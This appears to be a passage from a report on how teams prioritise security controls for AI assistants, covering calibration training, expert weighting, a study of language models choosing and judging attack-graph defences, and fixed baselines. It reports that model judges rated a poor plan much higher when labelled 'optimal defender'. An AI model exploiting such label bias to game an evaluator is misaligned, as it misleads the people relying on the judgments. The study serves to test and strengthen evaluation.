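An estimator is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Most people's estimates are too extreme. ScienceBlog describes a study in which people who said they were completely certain were wrong more than a quarter of the time, and about 96% of participants would have scored better if they had been less confident in every answer. A two-minute warning about overconfidence, with graphs of earlier participants' results, improved accuracy.

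In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested longer training on 153 business students who forecast American college football games. Less than 30 minutes of the more demanding version modestly reduced overconfidence. The skill may not transfer to estimating how often attackers will beat a filter, because those estimates may never get a clear answer, while football forecasts get one within days.

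*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested an AI model as the teacher. In the experiment, 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. At first they were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. They then practised while seeing the predictions of a model that was 94% accurate. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw probabilities that matched the model's true accuracy, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers.

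When participants later worked without the model, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated. Its calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from 0.063 to 0.041. A well-calibrated model that is nearly always right gives answers with near certainty, and people who are often wrong would be overconfident if they matched its confidence. Security teams that consult AI tools could face the same problem, although nobody in this experiment was judging security risks.

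Instead of training estimators, a team can give more weight to the better ones. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) does this with Cooke's classical model. Each expert first gives a best guess and a range for questions whose answers the analyst can check, such as how many new types of ransomware appeared in the last year. The analyst uses these responses to decide how much weight to give each expert's later estimates.

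The order of the fixes can depend on how much weight each engineer's estimate gets. Suppose one engineer expects the better email filter to miss 5% of planted emails and another expects 25%. With equal weights, the average is 15%, and the filter stays ahead of the allow-list. If the second engineer has the better record and gets three-quarters of the weight, the average rises to 20% and the allow-list moves ahead.

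### Can language models choose the fixes?

Malacaria and Zhang tested this in *Structured but Fragile*, published in August 2026. They drew seven attack graphs of six to 30 nodes, based on real kinds of attack, including ransomware and the sabotage of industrial machinery. For each graph, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had to choose a set of controls at three or four budget levels, which gave 27 problems. The goal was to minimise the attacker's chance of success along their best remaining path, and a solver found the optimal answer to each problem.

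The models came close to the optimum on the four smallest problems in the set but fell clearly short of it on the larger graphs. They still chose more consistently than two simple rules, one that picks the controls rated most effective and one that picks the controls that cover the most steps. Part of the shortfall may come from missing information rather than poor reasoning, because the models received only labels such as "high effectiveness, medium confidence", while the solver used numbers.

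Judging plans was less reliable than making them. The researchers asked a panel of the same four model families to rate all the plans without knowing their source. On the smallest graph, the panel's ratings closely followed the calculated risk, with a correlation of −0.87 (negative because better plans have lower risk). On the largest, the correlation was only −0.27. Of the four models' plans, Claude's were closest to the optimum, but the panel rated them lowest.

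Labels had a large effect on the scores. A deliberately poor plan scored 1.76 out of 6 when it was anonymous and 3.44 when the researchers labelled it "optimal defender". When the prompt asked for numerical scores and no longer mentioned risk reduction, the mislabelled poor plan beat the truly optimal one in 71% of comparisons. In another test, the researchers removed the graph and the names of the controls. The panel then gave its highest marks to the rule that picks the strongest controls, which had been among the worst when the graph was visible.

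The models could also rely on general knowledge over the details of the problem they were given. In a scenario about stolen payment cards, the panel favoured a plan built around a well-known type of encryption, although the plan didn't cover the attack paths in that graph well. This counts as a mistake in the test, but it might not be one in practice if the graph had left something out.

Newer models, available by the end of 2026, may well do better. The researchers recommend hiding the names of plans, always supplying the graph, and checking a model's advice against a solver. A model can write that solver itself. All four models wrote programs that, on 36 random graphs, found the optimal answer whenever they finished, though ChatGPT's ran out of time on one graph and Gemini's on seven. The office assistant's team has only 32 possible sets of fixes and can check them all in a spreadsheet,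 so a language model would probably help more by suggesting attack paths the team has missed.

### Should teams fix the basics first?

When estimates are this uncertain, a team could reasonably do much less ranking. It could first give every system a fixed baseline of well-understood controls, then rank only the weaknesses that remain. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is one such baseline for AI developers.

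A baseline takes little effort to choose, because one list can serve many systems and nobody has to draw a graph for each. The team makes no estimates, so bad estimates can't change the order. General controls such as limited permissions can also protect against attack paths that nobody has modelled. The approach suits defence against mass attackers particularly well.

Requiring the same baseline on every system uses engineering time where it removes little risk. Suppose the company requires file separation, knowledge-base checks and hardware keys on every AI assistant. These take seven engineer-weeks and leave the office assistant with a 0.187 chance of a leak, while the best use of the same seven weeks leaves a 0.052 chance. On an assistant that can't reach any confidential files, the baseline would achieve almost nothing.

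However, that comparison treats the analysis as free. If the team has to spend part of its seven weeks drawing the graph and making estimates, it has less time left for fixes:

| Weeks spent on analysis | Best fixes in the time left | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allow-list, hardware keys | 0.052 |
| 2 | Email filter, knowledge-base checks | 0.122 |
| 3 | Email filter, hardware keys | 0.205 |
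| None, baseline instead | File separation, knowledge-base checks, hardware keys | 0.187 |

The analysis is worth two weeks of the team's time but not three, even if all its estimates are right. A company with 50 similar assistants could reuse most of one analysis, which would favour ranking, while the baseline would suit a company with 50 very different systems better.

A baseline still involves guesswork, because whoever writes it has to judge which controls are worth requiring. A mistake in that judgment affects every system that follows the baseline, and if all the systems use the same filter, a flaw in it can make them all fail. A long list of required controls can also use up the available engineering time before the team reaches the weaknesses specific to its own system. For example, the office assistant's baseline takes all seven weeks and leaves out the allow-list.

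Cyber insurers and government certification schemes could help show how well baselines work, since they can see which organisations have the required controls and which later report incidents. A lower claim rate among certified firms would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because firms that volunteer for certification may already be more careful and insurers may refuse the weakest applicants. Comparing the same firms before and after they adopt the controls would be better evidence, especially if some adopted them earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their risk.

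Teams can limit the waste by keeping the baseline short and matching it to what each system can do. An assistant that can neither read confidential data nor act outside the company needs fewer controls than one that can do both. The strongest candidates are fixes that would be worth making even under pessimistic estimates. Hardware keys take only a week to install, so a long debate about their exact value could take more time than the installation. The allow-list takes six weeks or more, so an afternoon spent checking for a way around it is much easier to justify.
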